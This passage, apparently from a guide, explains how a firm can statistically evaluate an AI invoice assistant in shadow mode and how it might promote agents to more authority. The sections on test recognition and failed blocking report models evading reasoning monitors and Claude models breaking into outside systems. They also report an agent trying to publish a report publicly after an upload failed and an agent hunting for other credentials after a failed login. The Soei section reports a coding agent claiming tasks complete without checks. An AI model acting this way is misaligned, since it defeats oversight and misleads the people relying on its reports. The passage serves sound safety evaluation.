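This difference can decide whether the firm goes live, even though Ivers's own 20 cases are the same in both estimates. In the earlier calculation, a month of 100 cases saved $500 and each error cost $200. The firm comes out ahead at an error rate of 1.7%, where errors cost about $333 a month, but loses money at 4.5%, where they cost about $909.

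*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the uniform prior is not neutral, although it looks neutral. It gives even odds that the error rate is above 50%, which nobody believes about a product that forty departments pay for. Other priors that statisticians call uninformative give quite different answers when no errors have been observed. After ten cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate can be anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on which of these priors the analyst picks.

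The main example from Winkler and colleagues is a new dye for X-ray scans. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients given the new one had none. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's known risk. With a prior based on the old dye, the limit falls to 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues argue for openly using what is already known, and they describe a case in which a cautious estimate understated the risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the cautious upper limit for the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using the average put it at 5.3%. A firm working out expected costs should likewise use the average error rate and keep the upper limit for deciding whether a risk is tolerable.

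The danger in borrowing is that Ivers may not be like the other forty. Beta(2, 98) puts the chance of an error rate above 10% at about one in 2,800, so it takes a lot of bad news to shift it:

| Ivers's record so far | Estimate from a uniform prior | Estimate borrowing from other users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cases, no errors | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| 20 cases, 2 errors | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| 100 cases, 10 errors | 10.8% | 6.0% |

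If the assistant's true error rate on Ivers's invoices is 10%, the borrowed estimate is still only 6% after 100 cases. The sample of forty departments may also make the assistant look better than it is, because departments where it did badly have probably stopped using it.

One remedy is to include in the prior the chance that the user is unusual. The firm might give a 90% chance that Ivers is an ordinary user and a 10% chance that Ivers is an unusual one, for whom error rates average 10% (in the notation above, Beta(2, 18)). After 20 cases without errors, the estimate is 1.8%, almost the same as under the original prior. After 20 cases with two errors, it rises to 5.2%, instead of 3.3%.

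Taneja and Weber considered pooling evidence but decided against it for their own software, because they wanted each permission to depend on its own record and an auditor to be able to check a promotion by counting. Those are good reasons when cases are plentiful. But without pooling, a department with 20 cases must either wait a very long time or decide on instinct, which means relying on an unwritten prior.

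### Stopping at the right time

A manager who checks the record every Friday and authorises the AI the first time it looks good will authorise too many bad AIs, because each check gives a bad AI another chance to pass by luck. An AI with a true error rate of exactly 1% would pass a test of 299, 473 or 628 cases about 5% of the time if the firm chose one of those totals in advance. If the firm instead starts with 299 cases, extends to 473 if there has been an error, and extends again to 628 if there has been another, the same AI would pass about 9% of the time.

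Resetting the count to zero after every error has the same flaw, although it looks much stricter. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 5% failure rate needs 392 approvals on average to produce 59 clean ones in a row. They present this as what promotion requires, but it also means that an agent with the failure rate the rule was supposed to exclude will eventually pass if the firm keeps waiting for a clean run.

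Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a method that allows a check after every case. The firm chooses an error rate it would be happy with, say 1%, and one it would not accept, say 5%. It then keeps a running score of how much better the 1% rate explains the record than the 5% rate. A clean case is about 1.042 times (0.99 ÷ 0.95) as likely from a 1% AI as from a 5% one, so each clean case multiplies the score by 1.042. An error is five times as likely from the 5% AI, so each error divides the score by 5. The firm stops when one rate is 19 times better supported than the other. That threshold, 0.95 ÷ 0.05, keeps the chance of rejecting a 1% AI and the chance of passing a 5% one at roughly 5% each.

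Seventy-two clean cases in a row are enough, since each one multiplies the score by 1.042, and 1.042^72 is just over 19. An error divides the score by five, and recovering from it takes about 39 more clean cases.

| Errors so far | Authorise when the record reaches | Reject if the latest error comes by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 cases | – |
| 1 | 112 cases | – |
| 2 | 152 cases | Case 8 |
| 3 | 192 cases | Case 48 |

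If the results are checked only once, 59 cases without an error would rule out a 5% error rate. This procedure needs 13 more so that it can continue after an error. On average, it takes about 107 cases to reach a decision on an AI with a 1% error rate and about 64 on one with a 5% rate. Checking early does no harm because the procedure has no fixed length to cut short, as R-bloggers' *Sequential Analysis* (2015) explains. Chance variation can get a good AI demoted as well as a bad one promoted, so the method is also useful for reviewing authority that an AI already has.

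Wald's sequential test can need far fewer trials than a fixed-length test. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses it to check whether an updated AI agent still passes 90% of its tasks rather than 80%. In its worked example, a fixed-length test needs about 109 trials, while the sequential test needs about 52 on average if the agent is fine. Accepting more risk also shortens the test. Accendo Reliability, a site for reliability engineers, uses the same 1% and 5% rates for batches of factory goods but tolerates a 10% chance of passing a bad batch. With that tolerance, 55 clean cases would be enough for the assistant.

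Passing the test doesn't show that the error rate is below 1%. Taken alone, 72 clean cases are consistent with an error rate as high as 4.1%. The test compares only two rates, so an AI with a rate between them may pass or fail. One with a 3% error rate passes a little over a third of the time. If 3% would be unacceptable, the firm should set it as the upper rate before the test starts. Distinguishing 0.1% from 1% with the same risks of a wrong result takes 326 clean cases, plus about 254 more for each error.

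### Cases that fail together

All of these counts assume independent cases, but cases in office work are rarely independent. If the assistant misreads the layout of one supplier's invoice, it will probably misread that supplier's other invoices too. Lonkar notes that invoices from one supplier are not necessarily independent observations. BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an international standard for factory inspection, states that its plans work only if defects occur at random and independently.

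Suppose Ivers's 299 clean invoices came from 30 suppliers. In the worst case, the assistant gets each supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong, so the firm has tested it on only 30 independent cases. The upper limit on the share of suppliers whose invoices it would get wrong is then 9.5%, instead of 1%. The true limit is probably somewhere between the two, but the firm can't tell where from a clean record, which contains no errors from which to measure clustering. Taneja and Weber therefore treat their thresholds as minimums, because correlation can only increase the number of cases needed.

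A shadow period should cover minimum numbers of both suppliers and invoices. It should also include at least one month end, if that is when Ivers's department gets its strange invoices. Three hundred cases spread over a quarter are more useful than the same number collected in a quiet fortnight.

### Rare errors and where to look for them

A 1% error rate might be fine if the errors are small, but a single £50,000 payment to a fraudster could cost more than the assistant saves in a year. Lonkar recommends a separate limit for each kind of critical error, so that excellent results elsewhere can't compensate for it. The firm then needs separate counts for wrong amounts, wrong payees and so on. The same invoices can serve for every count, but a 0.1% limit on wrong payees still requires 2,995 clean cases.

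Even a low failure rate makes at least one failure likely over many actions. Taneja and Weber calculate that 1,000 unattended actions with a failure rate of 0.5% have a 99.3% chance of at least one failure. The rate would have to be about one in 19,500 to reduce that chance to 5%, and proving such a rate takes some 58,000 clean cases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes a similar distinction about safety tests in which a developer hopes that an agent will fail at a dangerous task. A record of only failed attempts is evidence about single attempts, but the risk after release comes from many attempts.

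Some tasks will never produce enough cases, and Jarmak concludes that the local record can't justify wider authority for such actions. The firm then has to rely on a ceiling or a second signature, as it would for the £50,000 payment.

A firm can make sure that it checks the risky cases that do occur. Comparing amounts is quick, but finding out what really happened to an invoice takes a person's time, so evaluators usually investigate only a sample. A random sample consists mostly of routine work. In Jarmak's example, a stream of 1,000 items contains 950 routine ones, 30 borderline ones and 20 clear defects. A random sample of 100 would include about two defects, and missing one of them would change the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak recommends dividing the cases into groups (strata) and deciding in advance how many to draw from each.

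For Ivers's invoices, the obvious groups are by size (figures invented):

| Invoice | Share of all invoices | Checked | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £500 | 90% | 60 | 1 | 1.7% |
| £500 to £5,000 | 9% | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Over £5,000 | 1% | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The evaluators found 6 errors in 130 cases, or 4.6%, but that figure describes their sample, which they deliberately filled with large invoices. To estimate the error rate on Ivers's real work, they have to weight each group by its share:

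0.90 × 1.7% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.01 × 20% = 2.2%

The firm needs both the overall rate and the group rates, because if it saw only the 2.2% it might authorise everything, even though the large invoices plainly aren't ready. Two errors in ten cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 50%, so the 20% is a poor estimate but a good reason to check more cases. The firm should choose cases at random within each group and include some on which Ivers and the assistant agreed, since both can miss the same duplicate.

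### When the AI changes during the count

The software will probably change within sixty weeks. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, a task with five cases a week produces about 65 cases per version, and 65 clean cases give a limit of 4.5%. If the count restarts with each version, the firm will never reach 299 cases.

Jarmak takes the strict view and cites research in which trivial edits to a prompt changed more than 10% of a model's predictions on some tasks, so even small changes may not be safe. The cleanest solution is to keep one version fixed for the whole count. If a provider offers no stable version number, Jarmak advises recording the evaluation dates and treating later differences as possible signs that the model has changed.

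If the firm can't freeze the version, it can run the new release on all the stored inputs in an afternoon and look at every decision that differs. A few new errors on old invoices would be reason enough to start again. If the decisions all match, the firm has some grounds for carrying part of the old record forward, much as it borrows from other users. It might count each old case as half a case, so that 200 clean cases under the old version are worth 100 under the new one. The half is a guess, and the firm should choose it before the replay so that the number of cases it still needs doesn't influence the choice.

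## What a shadow record cannot show

Logging more cases narrows the range of plausible error rates, but only for errors that show up in the log. If Ivers and the assistant both overlook duplicate invoices, 3,000 cases will contain more overlooked duplicates than 300, but none will appear in the log as errors. Shadow mode itself creates other gaps, because nobody finds out what the assistant's decisions would have led to.

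### Agreement and correctness

Jarmak gives an example in which two raters each pass 90 items out of 100 and fail the other 10. With Ivers and the assistant as the raters, it looks like this:

| | Assistant passes | Assistant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ivers passes | 85 | 5 |
| Ivers fails | 5 | 5 |

They match on 90 invoices, so the agreement rate is 90%. But two raters who each passed 90% of invoices at random, without reading any, would also match most of the time:

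0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Kappa is low here because both failed only 5 of the 15 invoices that at least one of them failed. If both had passed every invoice, they would have agreed 100% of the time, but kappa would be undefined because the agreement expected by chance would also be 100%, and neither would have shown any ability to spot a bad invoice.

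Kappa depends on how common each label is, so a firm can't directly compare its kappa for invoices with its kappa for refunds. Kappa also measures only agreement. If the AI and the person disagree on a share *d* of yes-or-no decisions, and the person is wrong on a share *h*, the AI's error rate can be from |*d* − *h*| to *d* + *h*. If Ivers is wrong on 4% of invoices and the assistant disagrees with Ivers on 10%, the assistant is wrong on between 6% and 14%. Its error rate is 6% if it was right every time Ivers was wrong, and 14% if it repeated all of Ivers's mistakes.

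To narrow that range, somebody has to find out which answers were right. Jarmak recommends that experts label a sample independently using written criteria, discuss their disagreements, revise the criteria and try again on new items. One team Jarmak cites kept going until its six annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 before testing an automated annotator.

With reliable labels, the firm can count missed problems and false alarms separately. In another of Jarmak's examples, a checker flags 32 of 40 bad items and 12 of 80 good ones, so it catches 80% of the bad items and wrongly flags 15% of the good ones. If only 20 invoices in 1,000 are bad, the checker would make 16 correct flags and 147 false alarms at those rates, and Ivers would investigate about nine good invoices for every bad one.

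### What an approval is worth

The person's decisions may be weak evidence too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a command.

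Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous and that reviewers like these approve every safe one. They would also approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones. An approved command would then have a 0.87% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% before review, so their approval is almost no evidence of safety.

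The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care with their own company's money. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Still, Ivers also works through a queue and mostly clicks "approve", and in a shadow log the firm measures the assistant against those clicks. The firm could get a rough value for *h* by slipping a few invoices with known faults into the queue, with payment blocked, and seeing how many Ivers catches.

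An approval is also evidence about only one action. Anthropic's automatic checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for consent.

### Refused loans and blocked payments

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working as a student for a company that wanted AI to help with small loans. Loan officers made the decisions, and the company recorded repayments. The company could easily check the AI when it would have refused a loan that the officers granted, but had no repayment record to check it against when the officers had refused the loan.

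| | Officer grants the loan | Officer refuses the loan |
|---|---|---|
| AI would grant it | Repayment known | Repayment unknown |
| AI would refuse it | Repayment known | Repayment unknown, but neither would have lent |

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the person's decision selects which cases get an outcome, or label. The missing outcomes that matter are in the top-right cell, where the AI would grant a loan that the officers refused. Suppose the AI would grant 550 loans, of which the officers granted 500, and 25 of those 500 borrowers defaulted (invented figures). Nobody knows whether the other 50 would have repaid. If all of them would have, the AI's default rate is 4.5%, and if none would have, it is 13.6%. If the officers had refused 150 of the AI's choices instead of 50, the range would be 3.8% to 26.9%. A shadow record is therefore least informative about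 an AI that would act differently from the people it shadows. Outcomes are also missing after a demotion, because the AI's own decisions no longer produce them.

Payment firms have this problem with fraud. Stripe tells businesses that they cannot know which blocked charges would have turned out to be fraudulent. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about Stripe's fraud detection, Manapat proposes adding some randomness to live decisions so that the firm sees a few of those outcomes.

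A firm might take the 1,000 least risky payments that it blocked this month and let a random 5% through. If 4 of those 50 prove fraudulent, each represents 20 blocked payments, so the firm would estimate that 80 of the 1,000 were fraudulent and 920 came from honest customers. With so few cases, the true number of frauds could be anywhere from about 22 to 192. The experiment also doesn't measure fraud among the riskiest payments, because no sensible firm would let those through just to collect data.

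Lenders have tried the same thing on a larger scale. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses records from Monedo, a lender that had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of these, 66% went bad (the borrower fell at least three months behind), compared with 39% of the loans approved in the normal way. An evaluator who had looked only at normal approvals would have badly underestimated how often loans to the whole pool of applicants would go bad. The experiment was expensive, since about 1,300 of the random loans went bad.

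Blind expert review is cheaper. The expert sees the case as it arrived, without the AI's decision, the original person's decision or the outcome. This works well when the documents contain the answer, as with a duplicate invoice, but no expert can tell from an application form whether a refused borrower would have repaid. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. AI may be able to detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test, but human experts can't. Confirming the disease takes an ultrasound scan, which many patients never get, and a panel of cardiologists couldn't supply the missing diagnoses by rereading the electrocardiograms.

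### Estimating what the AI would have achieved

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision-maker would have done from the results of another. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each case. Let μ be the policy that made the recorded decisions and π the AI's policy. For case *i*, with information *x*, action *a* and result *r*, the simplest estimate is

V(π) = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

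Each result is weighted by how much more likely the AI was to take that action. If the AI would have taken it three times as often, the result counts three times.

Recohut's tutorial *Evaluating a New Fraud Policy with DM, IPW, and DR Methods* has a log of four payments, small enough to work through by hand. The weights in this table follow from the tutorial's probabilities.

| Fraud risk | Action taken | Probability under old policy | Probability under new policy | Weight | Result |
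|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Blocked | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 3% | Allowed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | +20 |
| 1% | Allowed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | +10 |
| 9% | Allowed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | −20 |

The old policy averaged +2.5 per payment. The estimate for the new one is (0 + 20 + 10 − 180) ÷ 4, or −37.5, which is absurd because no payment in the log lost more than 20. Nearly all of that estimated loss comes from the last row, an unlikely decision that happened to go wrong. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by four gives −13.5, which is possible, but one payment still largely determines the result. With thousands of cases the estimate becomes stable, provided no single case has an enormous weight.

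The method also needs overlap. Whenever the AI might take an action, the person must have had some chance of taking it in a similar case. If Ivers never pays an invoice without a purchase order, μ is zero for those payments, and the log contains no results to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that experts who agree with one another make this problem worse, because some kinds of case then almost never have a recorded outcome.

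A shadow record may also leave out information the person used, such as Ivers's belief that the last two chairs were coming on Thursday. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), an evaluator can get exact estimates if there is overlap and the recorded information accounts for the person's choice. If the person knew more than the log contains, the evaluator may get only a range. Joshi and colleagues recommend using both silent trials and off-policy evaluation, and checking how much the estimates depend on such assumptions.

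The corrections did poorly on Monedo's loans. Reweighting was no better overall than ignoring the refused applicants. A "doubly robust" estimate, which combines reweighting with predictions of the missing results, was typically off by about 12 percentage points on the share of bad loans, compared with under 4 when refusals were ignored. Kozodoi and colleagues had to adapt this method to lending, so it may do better elsewhere. They reduced the typical error to 1.3 points with a method that fills in the missing outcomes using prior estimates of each refused applicant's risk. They could compare the methods only because Monedo had paid for the random loans.

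### When the task has many steps

The assistant's email about the missing chairs never went out, so everything the assistant did next was in a situation Ivers had created. An AI that matches the person 98% of the time at each step will differ somewhere in about a third of 20-step tasks (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). After the first difference, the log shows how the AI would continue the person's work, but not how it would continue its own, which is what the firm wants to know.

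In driving, the gap can be large. In an open-loop test, a model is given a moment from a recorded drive and plans what to do next, but its plan has no effect on the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car and so determines what the model sees next. Shadow mode is open-loop because a person is driving.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. In the open-loop test, four of the models planned 86–95% of the turns successfully. When the same four controlled the car in realistic simulators, they completed only 9–68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100% of the time.

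The failures began with small errors. Turning the car by 4° as it entered the junction made a model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise completed. Correcting the direction of each plan, usually by less than 2°, rescued about half of the failed turns on which the researchers tried it. The recorded drives contained few such errors for the models to recover from, because a human had kept the car on course.

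An AI can even improve on an open-loop test while getting worse on a closed-loop one. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, used a common method to further train a released driving model. Its open-loop score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but its closed-loop success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1%, and collisions rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The training rewarded good complete plans, but a car carries out only the start of each plan before making a new one. A slight error in speed at the start hardly affects the score for one plan, but the car repeats it with every new plan. When the researchers instead trained the model on the consequences of its own driving, its success rate reached 95.2%.

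The choice of score matters too. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for the same models on both kinds of test. Distance from the human driver's path, the closest measure to an agreement rate, did not reliably predict closed-loop performance. The rank correlation was −0.36 across seven models, where −1 would be perfect because a smaller distance is better. A score built from collisions, staying on the road, progress and similar measures predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models.

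That is encouraging for firms that score consequences instead of counting matches. But eight models is a small sample, and a good ranking doesn't give any model's failure rate. The safest model by most of the open-loop measures ranked third overall in open loop and fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest a "snowball effect", in which a car that drives slightly too slowly misses a green light, waits, falls behind and eventually runs out of time.

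*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends using both kinds of test, partly because open-loop scores often penalise a different but good manoeuvre. Simulation can fill in what would have happened next. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) reruns a simulated scene with only the car's action changed, since a real drive has only one outcome. Waymo, which operates driverless cars, simulates the few seconds after a human takes over to see whether there would have been a collision. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) calls the results "informative, but not definitive". *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that uses the same idea to identify unnecessary takeovers.

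An accounts department could simulate the supplier's reply, but it would have to guess what suppliers say. It may be easier to split the task. The firm could use shadow mode to test the assistant's decision to query the chairs, then let the assistant send its queries in a supervised trial and see how suppliers reply.

### People who start to rely on it

Once the assistant's answers appear on the screen, Ivers may check less carefully, or may ignore the assistant even when it is right.

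*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of change in a courtroom. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a risk formula recommended either cash bail or release without payment for each person under arrest. The judge saw the recommendation only at randomly chosen hearings. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had, but the judge's error rate did not change. If the court had judged the formula by the agreement rate, it would have mistaken this increase for an improvement.

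The researchers faced selective labels too, since nobody knows how a person held to cash bail would have behaved if released without it. Because the hearings that included the recommendation were chosen at random, they could still estimate the difference in errors between hearings with and without it. They could calculate only a range for the errors the formula would make alone, but that was enough to show that it made more errors than the judge on two of the three outcomes. The formula used nine facts about age and criminal history, so a modern AI might do better, and people might respond to it differently.

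Reliance can also grow over time. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Shadow mode can't show a decline like this, however long it runs. The firm could look for such a decline in the supervised trial by showing Ivers the assistant's answer on a random half of the invoices and hiding it on the rest. That would delay some of the savings but show whether Ivers decides better with the assistant's help.

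### An AI that recognises the test

An AI might behave more carefully when it thinks it is being evaluated. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's tests and risks, found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was in an evaluation. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so reading the assistant's reasoning is only a partial check.

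An AI may recognise a test without changing its behaviour because of it, and a system card can't settle what an invoice assistant would do. Shadow mode has an advantage over invented test cases because its invoices are real, but the setting may still look unusual to the AI if, for example, every payment tool fails. The firm can compare the assistant's decisions on similar invoices before and after authorisation. If the assistant queried 8% of part-deliveries in shadow mode and queries 2% once its payments are real, the firm should find out why before relying on the shadow record.

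### When the blocking fails

Shadow mode is harmless only while the AI's actions stay inside it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told the tests were simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

An AI may also look for a way around a block. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automatic checker stopped it. In another, an agent whose login failed began searching files for other credentials. An invoice assistant with read-only access could do the same if somebody had left a payment password in a shared folder.

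The firm should therefore block every outgoing route using controls outside the assistant, and keep other credentials out of its reach. Before the first invoice arrives, someone should log in as the assistant, try to pay £1 to the firm's own account and email a colleague, and confirm that both attempts fail. Even reading can have effects, because if the assistant opens a supplier's message and the mail system marks it as read, Ivers may never notice the message.

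## Promotion rules for software agents and the tests of them

If the assistant's shadow record on Ivers's invoices looks good, the firm needs a rule for deciding what authority to give the assistant based on that record. Researchers and companies proposed several such rules for software agents in 2026. The proposals differ on what counts as evidence for promoting an agent and whether a person must approve the promotion. None of the proposals reports promoting an agent under its rule and then counting the agent's mistakes.

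### Counting corrections

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an agent a separate level of authority for each skill, its term for a task type. The same agent could pay invoices on its own while still only drafting refunds.

| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe only | Studies how people do the work, and produces nothing | Discusses the agent's inferences with it |
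| L0, sandbox | Writes isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Produces outputs intended for use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| L2, autonomous | Does the work alone | Steps in for exceptions |

An agent leaves the observe-only stage when a person authorises it to start drafting, after a set number of sessions. It has produced nothing by then, so there are no results to judge. Promoting it without results is a small risk, because a person will review every draft.

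None of these tiers is shadow mode. In the observe-only stage, the agent makes no decisions to compare with Ivers's, and from L0 onwards, the reviewer sees the agent's decisions.

Promotion from L0 to L1, or from L1 to L2, depends on how often people correct the agent. The firm divides the agent's outputs for one skill into windows of N consecutive outputs, which do not overlap, and calculates for each window:

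correction rate = outputs that a person corrected ÷ N

Suppose the assistant is at L1 on Ivers's invoices and the firm uses windows of 50. Ivers corrected 8 invoices in the first window, then 5, 3 and 2 (all the figures in this example are invented). The promotion decision looks like this:

| Condition | Figures | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The correction rate is lower than three windows earlier | 4%, down from 16% | Yes |
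| The correction rate is within a fixed limit | 4%, with a limit of 5% | Yes |
| Enough outputs reach a passing score from a quality scorer | 47 of 50, with 45 required | Yes |
| A person authorises the promotion | Ivers's manager signs | Yes |

The assistant moves to L2 and starts paying invoices on its own. A firm without a validated scorer, such as a model that grades outputs, skips the third row but still needs the signature.

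Two corrections in 50 are compatible with a true correction rate of up to about 12%, well over the firm's own limit. Repeated checks increase the chance of promoting an assistant that exceeds the limit. With these settings, an assistant that needed correcting on 10% of invoices and never improved would still meet both correction-rate conditions at about one check in ten. Over ten checks, it would have about a two-thirds chance of meeting them at least once. Unless the scorer objected, only the signature requirement could then prevent its promotion.

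The comparison with three windows earlier is meant to distinguish real improvement from normal variation, but it holds back agents that are good from the start. An assistant that needed no corrections three windows ago fails because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. One that steadily needs correcting on 1% of invoices would meet both conditions at only about 27% of checks. The firm could fix this by dropping the comparison whenever both rates are already within the limit.

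The agent also changes slightly between windows, because the system stores each correction and uses relevant ones to steer later outputs. These changes are meant to improve the agent, but they leave the latest 50 invoices as the only direct evidence about the version that the firm would promote.

The pilot tested other parts of the system. One model answered 40 to 60 prompts with each version of the set-up, and another model graded the answers on six qualities. The average grade was 0.717 when the answering model could only look things up in an expert's material. It rose to 0.957 after Weber and Taneja turned that material into explicit guidance on the expert's methods and style.

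They then moved the prompts to a new topic, which is close to giving an agent a new task type. The average fell only to 0.930, but the grade for giving a clear and realistic next step was 0.770. A firm that tracked only the average could easily have missed this. Combining several candidate answers brought the average back to 0.957 and raised the next-step grade to 0.905.

No agent moved between tiers in the pilot, and the model graded the answers before any person had corrected them. The pilot therefore did not test whether the promotion rule is safe. Its results also have no confidence intervals, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

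### Evidence beyond corrections

CHAP, the draft standard by Shahid and colleagues, has a true shadow mode, and its trial mode corresponds to a supervised trial. In production, each organisation's policy determines how much of the agent's work people review.

Shahid and colleagues recommend that the evidence for a promotion include the agent's rates of agreement, human override, and abstention, its incidents and cost, and whether its performance holds up across shifts and teams. They set no thresholds, because an override rate that is acceptable for marketing copy could be disastrous for insurance claims.

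One example of a promotion check requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents or policy violations, limits on overrides and rejections, and sign-off from people in specified roles. The abstention rate must also fall within an expected band, so an agent can fail by asking for help too rarely.

A firm shouldn't copy this example unchanged, because it leaves out the agreement rate. In another of the draft's examples, nobody reviews an agent's output in shadow mode. Such an agent would have no overrides or rejections, however bad its decisions were, so it could reach trial mode without anyone having checked them.

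With this format, the log can record whether a person's edit kept the agent's decision or replaced it, which a plain correction rate doesn't show. If Ivers softens the email about the two missing chairs, the assistant made the right decision but worded it badly, whereas if Ivers pays for all 40 chairs, that replaces the decision. A firm that counts both edits as corrections could hold back an agent whose only problem is its wording.

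Corrections and overrides both depend on a reviewer's opinion. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) look for proof that doesn't depend on one. They analysed 45 sessions of one developer's work with a coding agent, and treated the agent's statement that a job was done as a claim that needed evidence. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any independent check, such as a test, after the last edit. The agent also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, but 186 of them (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the claim.

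The proposed levels run from L0, where the agent only suggests code, to L4, where it merges and deploys code unattended. An agent must meet a level's gate separately for each class of task. L3, for example, lets agents build on one another's work and requires that checks support at least 95% of the agent's claims of completion on a reference set of tasks. In the 45 sessions, checks supported 42.2% of such claims.

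Nobody can run these gates yet. The prototype detects that a test ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as proof. Khan and Kumar K S have not built the part that would enforce the levels, and they give no evidence that their proposed target of 95% is enough. Their approach would still suit invoices well, because the log could show whether the assistant opened the delivery note before it chose an amount, regardless of what Ivers thought of the result.

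Valid evidence can stop applying, for instance when the vendor replaces the model. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) therefore separates validity from applicability. Evidence supports a promotion only if it is valid and applies to the current system and its conditions.

For promotions, Shajari also wants evidence from sources the agent doesn't control, such as protected logs, hidden tests or human review. Evidence from one setting may carry over only partly to another. For example, an agent that does well at paper trading, which uses no real money, has shown that it can respect limits, but not how it copes when an order is only partly filled or when its own trades move the price.

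### Who may promote, and what counts as a promotion

Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise every promotion, as does the example from Shahid and colleagues. Khan and Kumar K S grant a level when the agent's scorecard meets the gate, with no separate signature. In Shajari's design, software works out how much authority the evidence supports, within a fixed ceiling, and the policy of whoever is responsible for the agent may also require human approval. The agent can ask for more authority but can't judge whether its own evidence is good enough.

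A person's sign-off is useful when the numbers are as noisy as they were in Ivers's four windows, but only if that person looks at more than the same four numbers. Sign-off would add less with thousands of cases and reliable outcomes.

Some changes widen authority without looking like promotions. Shajari catches these by comparing the requests that the agent could make before and after the change. The promotion conditions apply whenever

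requests allowed afterwards \ requests allowed before ≠ ∅

which means that the agent can now do at least one thing it couldn't do before. Suppose the firm lowers the assistant's invoice limit from £5,000 to £2,000 and, at the same time, lets it approve refunds of up to £50. Its total spending power has probably fallen. But it has never been allowed to approve a refund, so the firm needs promotion evidence for refunds. Meeting the conditions is necessary but not sufficient, since another part of the policy can still keep the agent where it is.

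Shajari tested parts of the scheme on an open-source trading program connected to a simulated broker.

| What happened in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to trade options, which were outside its scope | Refused |
| A less tested model replaced the tested one | Authority narrowed |
| The market entered conditions that the evidence didn't cover, then returned to normal | The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stopped, then the agent regained its authority |
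| The same loss of evidence occurred under two different policies | One gave a $1,000 limit and no live trading, the other $5,000 with live trading |
| Somebody changed the dashboard's colour theme | Nothing changed |
| An order approved before a cut in authority arrived after it | Refused before it reached the broker |

The software followed its rules in each case, but identical evidence under the two policies produced limits that differed by a factor of five. Anyone comparing vendors therefore learns little from hearing that an agent has "met the evidence requirements" unless they also know the policy that sets them.

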